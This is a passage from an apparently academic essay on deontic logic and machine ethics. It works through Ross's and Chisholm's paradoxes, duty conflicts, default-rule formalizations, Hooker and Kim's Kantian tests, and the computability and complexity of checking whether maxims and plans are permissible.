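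The hidden premise concerns the word "best". Suppose that some worlds are incomparable and that a world counts as best if no other world is better. Transitivity then makes the three judgements inconsistent only if the number of worlds is finite. Nobody had noticed this before. Sledgehammer proved the inconsistency for models with up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. They don't recommend using infinite models to avoid the inconsistency, because if worlds keep getting better, there may be no best one. "All the best worlds are p-worlds" is then true for every p, so everything is obligatory.

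The tools are fast enough for this kind of exploration. Isabelle checked Parent and Benzmüller's main file, which contains 82 problems, in under two minutes on an ordinary Apple computer. But Sledgehammer lists the facts a proof uses without showing the steps, whereas Nitpick describes its models in full.

### Mail the letter or burn it

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, whom the Andersons follow) published a puzzle about obligation. Let m be "you mail the letter" and b be "you burn it".

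1. m → (m ∨ b) is a theorem of logic.
2. O(m → (m ∨ b)), because every theorem is obligatory.
3. Om → O(m ∨ b), by axiom K.

In standard deontic logic, if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it, and you can fulfil this second obligation by burning it. Permission has the same problem. Pm ("you may mail it") implies P(m ∨ b), but in English "you may mail it or burn it" normally means that you may do either.

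The usual defence is that O(m ∨ b) is only a consequence of the norms. Burning the letter still violates Om. The defence is fair, and O(m ∨ b) would hardly mislead a person. But a program that worked through its obligations one at a time could satisfy O(m ∨ b) by burning the letter, so its designer would have to keep the original norms separate from their consequences.

One could instead give up the rule behind the puzzle, which Wright calls the inheritance of obligations: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. But sensible arguments also use this rule. Suppose that Smith ought to fight in the war or do alternative service, O(f ∨ a), and that Smith ought not to fight, O¬f. Together these give O((f ∨ a) ∧ ¬f). Since a follows from (f ∨ a) ∧ ¬f, inheritance gives Oa, so Smith ought to do alternative service. Moving to a dyadic logic doesn't help either, because if the best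 worlds are all worlds where you mail the letter, they are all worlds where you mail it or burn it.

Deontologists have a further reason to dislike the inference. O represents what ought to happen but not why. If you promised to mail the letter, the promise is your reason for mailing it, but it isn't a reason for mailing-or-burning it.

### Chisholm's four sentences

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a harder puzzle in 1963:

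1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

In English these sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the most literal translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two imply Ot by K, and the last two imply O¬t, but D rules out having both. Benzmüller and colleagues' example of the company that processed Peter's data unlawfully has the same form.

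Other translations avoid the contradiction but make at least one sentence redundant:

| Second sentence | Third sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | Contradiction |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | The third follows from the first |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | The second follows from the fourth |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both are redundant |

In the second row, ¬g → ¬t is equivalent to g ∨ ¬t, so the third sentence follows from Og by the same inference that leads from mailing the letter to mailing or burning it. In the third row, g → Ot is true because Jones doesn't go.

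Dyadic deontic logic handles these sentences better, formalizing them as Og, O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. If the world where Jones goes and tells his neighbours ranks first, the world where he does neither ranks second, and the other two rank below them, then all four sentences are true when the second world is the actual one. They are also independent, since changing the ranking or the actual world can make any one of them false while the other three stay true.

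The drawback is that O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g no longer imply O¬t. Jones is staying at home, and if he stays at home he ought not to say he is coming, but in this logic we can't conclude that he ought not to say it. In fact, the unconditional obligation Ot is true, because in the best world he says he is coming.

System E does permit the conclusion once Jones's absence is settled, meaning that it holds at every world in the model, perhaps because the last bus has gone. But E's axiom □φ → O(φ|ψ) makes whatever is settled obligatory, so O¬g is true and Jones ought not to go. In any version of E that excludes conflicts, Og must then be false. The duty to help has disappeared, whereas a deontologist would say that Jones broke it. Attaching times to obligations would help, since Jones could have had the duty at noon and not at six, but someone would then have to specify which duties lapse and which ones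 people break.

### When duties conflict

Suppose a doctor promises in good faith to visit two patients at three o'clock, then finds that they live an hour apart. Let p and q stand for the two visits.

1. Op, because of the first promise.
2. Oq, because of the second.
3. O(p ∧ q), by agglomeration, the rule that two obligations add up to an obligation to do both.
4. O¬(p ∧ q), because the doctor doesn't make both visits at any world.
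5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict axiom D.

Standard deontic logic therefore rules out the doctor's dilemma by definition, but dropping D alone makes things worse. Wright shows that Op and O¬p give O(p ∧ ¬p) by agglomeration. Since everything follows from a contradiction, every act is then obligatory by inheritance.

Some logicians weaken one of these rules instead. Wright discusses a case where one statute requires punishing anyone who kills intentionally, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor kills someone intentionally. If obligations are inherited only from permissible acts, Op and O¬p both hold, but a court can't infer that the killer ought to go to prison. Wright objects that this restriction only stops the reasoning, when the conflict ought to prompt the court to change one of the legal rules or give one priority over the other.

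A deontologist could reasonably accept D for final verdicts. Wright points out that Kant excludes conflicts between obligations but allows conflicting *grounds* of obligation. On this view, the doctor has two grounds but only one obligation. But then O can't represent the grounds, which are much of what deontologists argue about. It is also hard to explain why the doctor owes the second patient more than sympathy if the doctor broke no duty.

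D is easier to defend as a requirement on law. Wright imagines a self-driving car that must hit either five people illegally crossing a motorway or a motorcyclist in the next lane. If manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, they will program the car to hit the motorcyclist, because one death costs less to compensate than five. They will program it to stay on course if the pedestrians' fault bars their claims. Wright thinks either rule can be just, provided a legitimate authority has chosen it. Legislators and courts then have to make the law consistent, and a logic that includes D can't help them find conflicts because D rules them out from the start.

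The philosopher David Lewis's rule for conditional obligation, which Parent and Benzmüller also put into Isabelle, can represent a dilemma. Under this rule, O(A|B) is true if there are no B-worlds, or if there is a world where A and B are both true and every B-world at least as good as it is also an A-world. If the doctor's two visits are in two worlds, neither of which is at least as good as the other, then Op and Oq are both true, O(p ∧ q) is false, and unrelated acts don't become obligatory. Nitpick confirms that a conflict doesn't make everything obligatory under Lewis's rule. But agglomeration fails, and so does the argument that Smith ought to do alternative service. A deontologist who believes in dilemmas might well accept this, though a programmer would lose many useful deductions.

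### Equivalent descriptions, different maxims

In possible-worlds semantics, the result of applying an operator such as O or □ to a sentence depends only on the worlds where the sentence is true. If Karli and Jan are the only candidates for a job, and exactly one of them gets it at every world, then "Karli gets the job" and "Jan doesn't get the job" are true at the same worlds, so the operator can't distinguish them. But writing a reference so that Karli gets the job, which sounds like friendship, is a different maxim from writing one so that Jan doesn't, which sounds like spite.

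Singh's system uses Isabelle to encode each sentence as a function from worlds to truth values, so it cannot distinguish maxims that differ only in goals that are true in exactly the same worlds. System E has a similar limitation for conditions, because one of its axioms implies that if φ and ψ are necessarily equivalent, O(χ|φ) is true exactly when O(χ|ψ) is.

Hooker and Kim's requirement that plans be as general as possible doesn't settle which description is right, because equivalent conditions are equally general. Their arrow ⇒ ("is sufficient reason for") seems to need to distinguish between equivalent conditions, since someone can regard Karli's success as a reason without regarding Jan's failure as one.

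Olson's logic handles this better. By rule R3, anyone who wills that Karli get the job also wills that Jan not get it, but no rule allows one to swap equivalent purposes inside a maxim. This creates the opposite problem, because "help Karli and Jan" and "help Jan and Karli" are also different formulas. The logic needs a criterion for when two formulas express the same maxim, and logical equivalence is too coarse.

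Wright would say that a law-abiding machine doesn't need any of this because legal duties concern outward conduct. On this view, it makes no legal difference whether someone diverts a runaway trolley to save five people or for fun. There is some truth in this, but Wright's own program defines murder as killing a person with malice, which is a state of mind. Even if the killer's intent matters legally and the motive doesn't, a judge sometimes has to consider more than outward conduct.

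### Exceptions: default rules or longer conditions?

Dyoub and colleagues regard ethical rules as default rules, which tolerate exceptions. They recommend answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which "not p" can mean that the program has no proof of p. Wright's case of the minor who kills looks like this:

- punish ← killer, not ¬punish
- ¬punish ← minor, not punish

The first rule means "punish a killer unless there is a proof that one shouldn't", and the second means "don't punish a minor unless there is a proof that one should". Given that the accused is both a killer and a minor, the program returns two answer sets, which are stable collections of conclusions. One contains "punish" and the other "¬punish", because accepting either conclusion blocks the rule that leads to the other.

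Wright thinks a program should display such choices and leave them to a court. Some systems automatically prefer the more specific rule, as when "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". But suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. A system that automatically preferred the more specific rule would excuse a soldier who had committed war crimes.

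In a larger example, Wright considers a witness who could protect someone by lying under oath. One rule requires truthful testimony, a second permits lying to prevent harm, and a third requires lying to prevent harm. Each rule may or may not have an exception, which makes eight combinations. The program eliminates all but three, in which the witness must tell the truth, may lie or must lie, respectively. If the court decides that preventing harm never excuses perjury, the programmer writes that exception into the second and third rules, and the only remaining answer is that the witness must tell the truth.

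In 2007, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used answer sets to model the case of lying to a murderer at the door, writing one program each for Aristotle, Kant and Kant's critic Benjamin Constant. In the Kantian program, one rule copies the speaker's maxim to everyone else, and another removes trust from anyone whose maxim is to lie. Wright complains that the results merely reflect Ganascia's own moral choices. The rules as Wright quotes them also make it unnecessary to universalize the maxim, because the speaker's own lie already removes trust in the speaker. In Constant's program, the speaker tells the truth only to those who deserve it. Wright notes that Constant's principle only permits lying to the murderer, but the program never produces an answer in which the speaker tells the truth.

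Hooker rejects the whole approach in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in a workshop volume edited by Nerode and Liu (2024), *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*. He argues that exceptions belong in the conditions of the rule. The plan to punish would become

killer(x) ∧ ¬minor(x) ⇒ punish(x)

The generalization principle already applies to an act together with its reasons, so whether the act passes can depend on any amount of context. A test proposition only has to state the outcome of reasoning, not the process that defeasible logics describe. Hooker proposes evaluating test propositions offline, in a system separate from the rules that run the machine.

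He is right that the test needs a definite plan. Wright also wants lawmakers to make exceptions explicit eventually, so they disagree largely about what to do until then. A person who promises to come to lunch would stop for an injured cyclist, a fire or a lost child, and could never list every such exception. Yet Hooker and Kim say that the conditions in an action plan must be jointly sufficient, meaning that the agent has decided to act whenever they all hold. By that standard, "I promised, so I will go" is not an action plan, and hardly anyone has one. Adding "unless something more important comes up" would cover every exception, but it would put an unexplained moral judgement into the conditions.

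A default rule at least tells the machine what to do before the list of exceptions is complete. Hooker's test could then apply to the plan the machine forms after accounting for the known exceptions. It would not cover an exception the machine discovers on the road, because nobody would have tested the resulting plan offline.

### What Hooker and Kim's symbols leave open

Hooker and Kim chose not to give their notation a formal semantics, so readers have to work out from their explanations which inferences it allows. They explain □S in two ways: the agent is rationally constrained to believe S, and it is irrational for the agent to deny S. These explanations give different results when the evidence calls for suspending judgement. Before a fair coin toss, it is irrational for the agent to deny that the coin will land heads, but the agent is not rationally constrained to believe that it will.

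Whether a plan passes can depend on how ◇ is read. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether a thief could still get away with stealing a watch if everyone stole. If □ means "constrained to believe" and ◇ is defined as ¬□¬, then ◇P(…) is true because the thief isn't constrained to believe that getting away with it would be impossible, so the plan passes. But Hooker (2024) explains ◇S as "it is rational to believe S, given available evidence". Evenly balanced evidence doesn't make it rational to believe that the thief could get away with it, so the plan fails.

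The arrow's meaning has also changed. In 2018, C(x) ⇒ A(x) meant that x takes C as sufficient reason for A. In 2024 it means that x *will* do A when C obtains. The argument about the watch needs the second meaning, because shops respond to thefts, not to people's opinions about what would justify theft. But the second meaning leaves out the agent's reasons, which the theory was meant to capture.

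Even with the meanings fixed, deriving the verdict on the watch requires rules that Hooker and Kim don't state. Let E be "everyone has the plan", G be "the thief gets away with it", and R be the remaining parts of the formula.

1. □¬P(E ∧ G). The thief must believe that E and G can't both be true.
2. ¬P(E ∧ G) → ¬P(E ∧ G ∧ R). If two things can't happen together, they can't happen together with a third.
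3. □¬P(E ∧ G ∧ R), if rationality requires believing what follows from a belief one must hold.
4. ¬◇P(E ∧ G ∧ R), so the plan fails.

The rules behind lines 2 and 3 are reasonable. A stronger rule, □p ∧ □q → □(p ∧ q), would be doubtful, because someone who writes a long book may have compelling evidence for each sentence and still have good reason to think the book contains a mistake.

A semantics would have to supply at least the following:

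- For each agent, the sets of beliefs that the evidence makes rational, including cases where the agent should suspend judgement.
- For each world, the worlds that are physically possible from there, and a threshold of likelihood if P means more than bare possibility.
- For each agent at each world, a list of action plans, stored as pairs of descriptions and not as sets of worlds, with a rule connecting plans to what people do.
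- A condition for when one act interferes with another. Bentzen and Lindner's test for causes, whether the effect would have occurred anyway, is a possible starting point.

With these in place, a programmer could translate the notation into Isabelle and use Nitpick to search for a model in which the theft passes. Benzmüller and colleagues would also want a proof that the translation is faithful. Nobody can give one yet, because Hooker and Kim haven't specified which of their formulas are valid.

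## Can the tests be computed?

Even with a semantics, a program isn't guaranteed to reach a verdict on many of these tests. A universal law test checks whether the background facts and a description of the agent's act are consistent with a sentence in which everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. In first-order logic, a program can work through all possible proofs in order of length. If the sentences contradict each other, it eventually finds the contradiction, but if they don't, it may search forever. Inconsistency is therefore semi-decidable and consistency isn't, so a machine can confirm that a maxim is forbidden but may never confirm that one is permitted. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) traces this limit to Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary first-order formula is valid.

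Running a model finder alongside the prover helps because finding a single model proves consistency. Together, they settle every case that has either a contradiction or a finite model. But some consistent sentences, including those that express some quite ordinary maxims, are true only in infinite models.

### Searches that never end

Take the maxim behind a pyramid scheme: "to make money, I will recruit somebody who joins after me." In the universalized world, everyone who wants money recruits a later member. Suppose the machine also has these facts:

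- Everyone wants money.
- Nobody joins after themselves.
- If y joins after x, and z joins after y, then z joins after x.

No contradiction follows, because there could be an endless line of people, each recruiting the next. But there is no finite model, since in any finite group somebody has no later member to recruit. So neither the prover's search for a contradiction nor the model finder's search for a finite model ever succeeds.

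Most people would say that pyramid schemes fail because the recruits run out. To reach that verdict, the machine needs to know that the number of people is finite, which first-order logic cannot express. It can express that there are at most nine billion people, but only in an absurdly long formula. The question as posed could also be settled by describing the endless line and proving that all the sentences are true of it. Because the general problem is undecidable, no single program can settle every case, but any particular case may still have a proof.

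Olson's rule permits a maxim exactly when no contradiction follows, so a machine can confirm that a maxim is impermissible but has no general way to confirm that one is permissible. It can also confirm that an act is obligatory, since this only requires the omission to be impermissible. But to confirm that Karli may either act or not, which is the right verdict for most everyday acts, the machine has to show that both the act and its omission are consistent.

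Olson's default forbids whatever the machine can't prove permissible. If an engineer takes "can't prove" to mean "hasn't proved within a minute", the default can give contradictory verdicts. Suppose Karli is considering a walk, and the machine runs out of time before proving that either taking or omitting it is permissible. Both then count as impermissible. But if omitting the walk is impermissible, the walk is obligatory, so Karli is both forbidden and obliged to take it. It would be better for the machine to report that it has no verdict.

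Hooker and Kim's ◇P is also a consistency test if we read it as "P is compatible with everything the agent must believe". A program can then confirm that a plan violates the generalization principle, but it can't always confirm that a plan satisfies the principle.

The results for the autonomy principle are more mixed. A program can confirm in one step that rescuing the pedestrian passes, because the rescuer's reasons contradict the pedestrian's. But if a plan passes only because the acts are compatible, the program may never confirm that it passes. It may also never confirm a violation, because that requires showing that the two sets of reasons are compatible.

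The utilitarian principle adds a quantifier over acts, which makes it second-order. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list all the valid sentences of second-order logic on its standard reading, so a machine is no longer guaranteed to eventually confirm any valid sentence, as it is in first-order logic. A designer can avoid this by giving the machine a finite list of available acts, so that it can check "for every act A′" with one comparison per act.

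This doesn't remove every difficulty, because Kim and colleagues count an alternative only if it passes the generalization and autonomy tests. Suppose a robot leaves a spare dose of medicine in the fridge when it could give it to a patient. To prove that this violates the utilitarian principle, a program has to show that some better act, such as giving the dose, passes both tests, and it may never be able to confirm that.

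### Three shoppers and a watch

Hooker and Kim's proposed solution is an "ethical blocks world", named after the toy worlds in which early AI programs stacked blocks on a table. Every agent in it would have a precisely defined action plan, and ethical assessment would be "a purely computational problem". They don't build one, but a small one is easy to set up.

Ann, Ben and Cal are in a shop. There are seven yes-or-no facts: whether each of them wants a watch, whether each of them steals one, and whether thieves can get away with it. That gives 2⁷ = 128 possible states. Ann's plan is "if I want a watch and can get away with stealing one, I will steal one." Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

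| Condition | States left |
|---|---|
| None | 128 |
| If two or more people steal, thieves can't get away with it | 96 |
| Somebody besides Ann wants a watch | 72 |
| Ann wants a watch, can get away with stealing one, and steals it | 3 |
| Everyone who wants a watch and can get away with stealing one does so | 0 |

No state is left, so the plan fails. The last two rows show that universalizing the plan produces the contradiction. Ann's theft succeeds in three states, and in all of them Ben and Cal don't steal. Without the fact that somebody else wants a watch, exactly one state passes the whole test, the one where only Ann wants a watch. So the verdict depends on an observation about the other shoppers, as Hooker and Kim say it should.

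The plan "if I want a watch, I won't steal one" passes. Ann can follow it along with everyone else in ten of the 72 states, and the program needs to find only one. A machine can confirm permissions as well as prohibitions in a finite world because it can check every state.

But checking every state soon becomes impractical. With n shoppers there are 2n + 1 facts, and therefore 2²ⁿ⁺¹ states. Ten shoppers give about two million states. Fifty give about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which would take 80 trillion years to check at a billion states a second. The number of facts grows even faster when they are about pairs of people. Recording who trusts whom among ten people takes 90 facts, which gives 2⁹⁰ states.

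Fortunately, a program doesn't have to go through the states one at a time. Write W for wanting a watch, S for stealing one and G for "thieves can get away with it". In a world of three people, "everyone has the plan" is just

(W(ann) ∧ G → S(ann)) ∧ (W(ben) ∧ G → S(ben)) ∧ (W(cal) ∧ G → S(cal))

This has no quantifiers, so the test becomes a satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the basic sentences makes the whole formula true. Satisfiability is in NP, the class of problems where a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as anything else in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves every satisfiability problem quickly, but existing solvers handle many large ones.

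The finite blocks world also reverses the asymmetry between permission and prohibition. In first-order logic, every prohibition has a finite proof, but a permission may have none. In the blocks world, a single state that anyone can check proves a permission, but the shortest proof of a prohibition may be extremely long.

Universal law tests are easier to compute because they treat everyone alike. Ben and Cal are interchangeable, so a program only has to record how many of the other shoppers want or steal watches, not which ones. For a hundred shoppers, this reduces the number of states from 2²⁰¹ to about 1.4 million.

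### Which plans may one interfere with?

The autonomy principle is harder to encode in a blocks world because it is circular. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this by ending their definition of an unethical plan with "and so on recursively". If we assume for simplicity that every plan below passes the other two principles, then a plan is ethical if and only if it interferes with no ethical plan.

This works well in a case of self-defence. A man plans to stab a passer-by out of revenge. She plans to walk home and to push his arm away if he attacks.

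1. Walking home interferes with nobody's plan, so it is ethical.
2. The stabbing interferes with walking home, so it is unethical.
3. The push interferes only with the stabbing, so it is ethical.

No other set of verdicts is consistent, but only because the model includes the walk home. If the stabbing and the push were the only plans, and each would prevent the other, it would be just as consistent to call the stabbing ethical and the push unethical. Real victims always have other plans, so a designer has to include them in the model.

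Suppose two drivers reach opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, and each plans to cross immediately. If Ann's plan is ethical, then Ben's interferes with an ethical plan, so it is unethical. Ann's plan then interferes only with an unethical one, so it is ethical, as assumed. The same reasoning works with the names swapped, so there are two consistent answers. The plans can't both be ethical, because they interfere with each other. They can't both be unethical, because then neither would interfere with an ethical plan, which would make both ethical.

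With three people there may be no answer. Ann, Ben and Cal have garages around a courtyard. For unrelated reasons, Ann plans to drive out and park across Ben's garage, Ben across Cal's, and Cal across Ann's. Each plan, if carried out, would prevent the next person from driving out.

- Suppose Ann's plan is ethical. Cal's plan interferes with it, so Cal's is unethical. Ben's plan interferes only with Cal's, so Ben's is ethical. But Ann's plan interferes with Ben's, so Ann's is unethical after all.
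- Suppose Ann's plan is unethical. Cal's plan interferes only with hers, so Cal's is ethical. Ben's plan interferes with Cal's, so Ben's is unethical. Ann's plan then interferes only with an unethical plan, so it is ethical after all.

We can represent the plans as a graph, with a dot for each plan and an arrow from each plan to every plan it interferes with. In graph theory, a *kernel* is a set of dots with no arrows between them, such that every dot outside the set has an arrow to some dot inside it. The ethical plans must form a kernel, because no ethical plan interferes with another and every unethical plan interferes with an ethical one. Conversely, any kernel gives a consistent set of verdicts.

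If the arrows form no cycles, there is exactly one kernel, and a program can find it quickly by starting with the plans that interfere with nothing. Moses Richardson proved in 1953 that a finite graph can lack a kernel only if it contains a cycle with an odd number of arrows, as the courtyard does. Václav Chvátal proved in 1973 that deciding whether any given graph has a kernel is NP-complete. This fits a theorem that Ronald Fagin published in 1974, which Stenseke also discusses. For finite structures, NP consists of exactly the questions that can be written as "there is a set or relation such that …", followed by a first-order condition. The question "Is there a set of plans that could be the ethical ones?" has that form.

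Kim and colleagues don't mention kernels, so this is only one reading of their text. On a more cautious reading, the program first marks plans that interfere with nothing as ethical, then marks plans that interfere with those as unethical, and so on until it can mark no more. This method is fast and gives the right verdicts on self-defence, but it leaves the bridge and courtyard cases undecided.

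The direction of the arrows also matters. Kim and colleagues' 2021 formula treats inconsistency between two plans as mutual, at least when the agents have the same beliefs. The arrows in the self-defence case then run both ways, which allows a second kernel containing only the stabbing. That kernel makes the stabbing ethical and the victim's walk home unethical because it interferes with the stabbing. Hooker and Kim's 2018 version avoids this result because interference has a direction, but it leaves some cases with no kernel and therefore no answer, whereas mutual arrows guarantee at least one kernel.

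The circularity extends to the utilitarian principle. Whether Ann may interfere with Ben's plan depends partly on whether his plan maximizes utility. Whether it does depends on which of his alternatives respect autonomy, and that may depend on whether Ann's own plan is ethical. A blocks-world implementation of all three principles would have to find verdicts that are consistent across all three.

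### Published results

Felix Lindner, who formalized the Formula of Humanity with Bentzen, has also studied the cost of judging whole plans. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use a standard planning language with a finite set of facts, a list of actions, an initial state and a goal. They add numbers for how good or bad each action and fact is, and events that happen at fixed times, such as a trolley moving forward. They ask how hard it is to check a given plan against six principles. (A journal article by the three of them followed in 2020.)

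| Principle | A plan passes if … | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions has a negative value | linear time |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would never remove a harm that remains at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm that remains at the end is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state is good overall | co-NP-complete |
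| Asimov's first law | no other plan would avoid a harm that remains at the end | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no state the agent could reach is better than the final one | PSPACE-complete |

Linear time means that doubling the length of the plan roughly doubles the running time. For problems in co-NP, a program can quickly check evidence that the answer is *no*, such as a set of actions whose omission would have prevented the harm. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time.

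The tests for harm are hard to compute because harm can depend on a combination of actions. Suppose a plan includes switching on a lamp and lighting a candle so that someone can see an object. Removing the light from only one makes no difference, because the other still lights the room. Removing every occurrence of the suspected means at once can also miss an effect. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it. A program may therefore have to try every combination, and a plan with 20 actions has over a million subsets. Lindner and colleagues point out that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formalization of double effect doesn't consider combinations of actions as causes.

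In the table, the deontological test takes less computation than the utilitarian one. It is easy only because someone has already assigned a moral value to each action, and the program looks up the values. This resembles checking actions against a chosen moral code. Hooker and Kim, Singh and Olson want to derive the values, and the linear-time result doesn't apply to their tests.

Results about the underlying logics vary just as widely. Stenseke reports that checking validity in common modal logics without quantifiers is decidable but usually PSPACE-complete. *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022) deals with the completeness and finite model property of the logic underneath Singh's system. A logic has the finite model property if every formula that isn't a theorem is false in some finite model. If it also has a complete and finite list of axioms, it is decidable,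 because running a prover and a model finder together always produces either a proof or a finite countermodel. Decidability of the underlying logic doesn't automatically extend to Singh's version, which adds quantifiers over maxims and agents.

Logics of agency can be much harder to compute with once groups act together. Stenseke cites a 2014 proof by François Schwarzentruber and Caroline Semmling that satisfiability is undecidable for a fragment of such a logic that logicians use to express obligations. This would matter to someone who wanted one program to answer every question about what groups ought to do together. It doesn't affect Bringsjord and colleagues' example of the two hospital robots, which involves only four outcomes.

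### The engineer and the switch

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) describes a kind of choice where one option is clearly right but no program can identify it in every case. In the paper's example, an engineer with a criminal past has written software for a railway switch and hands over the complete code. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if any input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working.

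The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Turing showed that no program can answer this question correctly in every case. The argument then goes like this:

1. Choose any program B and any input y for it.
2. Write switch software that, on receiving a signal of length n, simulates the first n steps of B on y. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train towards the workers.
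3. This software always finishes quickly, but some signal makes it dangerous if and only if B eventually stops on y.
4. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The robot is in the same position as a machine running Olson's test. It can discover that the software is dangerous by trying one signal after another, but if the software is safe, the robot may never be able to confirm it. An innocent engineer could therefore stay in custody forever.

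The proof is correct, but it concerns a factual question about software, with the moral rule already fixed. Any machine that has to predict what arbitrary code will do faces the same limit, whether or not ethics is involved. The robot's two options are also artificial, since it could release the engineer and refuse to install her software until she proved it safe. For real systems, Englert and colleagues similarly recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and an engineer who designs software with a proof in mind can avoid code that nobody could verify. Englert and colleagues also accept that undecidability is a worst-case result and that the difficult cases might be rare.

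Stenseke concludes from such results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is right if a perfect machine has to answer every possible question, but by that standard perfect chess coaches and tax advisers may be impossible too. Stenseke also draws an analogy with Rice's theorem. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Stenseke takes this to suggest that a moral language can't be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean. That doesn't follow, because two people can define "lie" differently and a program may still be able to check both definitions.

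### What limits a machine in practice?

The examples in this literature are far from these limits. The proof against Karli's false promise takes nine lines, and a laptop could check the three shoppers instantly. The AI provers of 2025 and 2026 can find much longer and less obvious proofs than these, so if a maxim contradicts a modest list of facts, they will probably find the contradiction. They can also help with permissions by constructing an infinite model, like the endless line of recruits, and proving that it works. If a strong prover searches a small set of facts for a day and finds no contradiction, that is decent evidence, though not proof, that there isn't one.

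A better prover also makes mistakes in the axioms more serious. Given Olson's printed rules, it would soon prove that every maxim with an unachieved purpose is impermissible. A weak prover might miss that proof, and its verdicts would then seem more sensible.

Comparing alternatives is harder to speed up. A robot that can choose among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the utilitarian principle requires that no permissible sequence be better than the one it chose. Planning programs usually examine only promising sequences, so failing to find a better one doesn't prove that none exists. Universal law tests avoid this search because they examine one plan at a time.

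Moral rules can also make planning faster by excluding options early. *Bounded Morality* (2026) models this by giving any course of action that breaks a rule a value of minus infinity, so that a planner can ignore it. But as the planner considers more people and looks further ahead, fewer options satisfy all the rules, and possibly none do. Kim and colleagues' braking example assumes that some plan always passes every test. In a finite world, a program could check whether that is true before anyone installed the rules in a car.

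Time limits matter most for self-driving cars. A car has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, too little for an open-ended search. Hooker's suggestion of testing plans offline largely solves this for situations that designers foresee. For other situations, the car needs a rule for what to do when the search runs out of time, and doing nothing is a poor choice at 100 kilometres an hour.

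A program can immediately find both answers for the two drivers at the bridge, so more computing power would not help them. They need a convention about who goes first, and either one would work as long as both drivers follow it.
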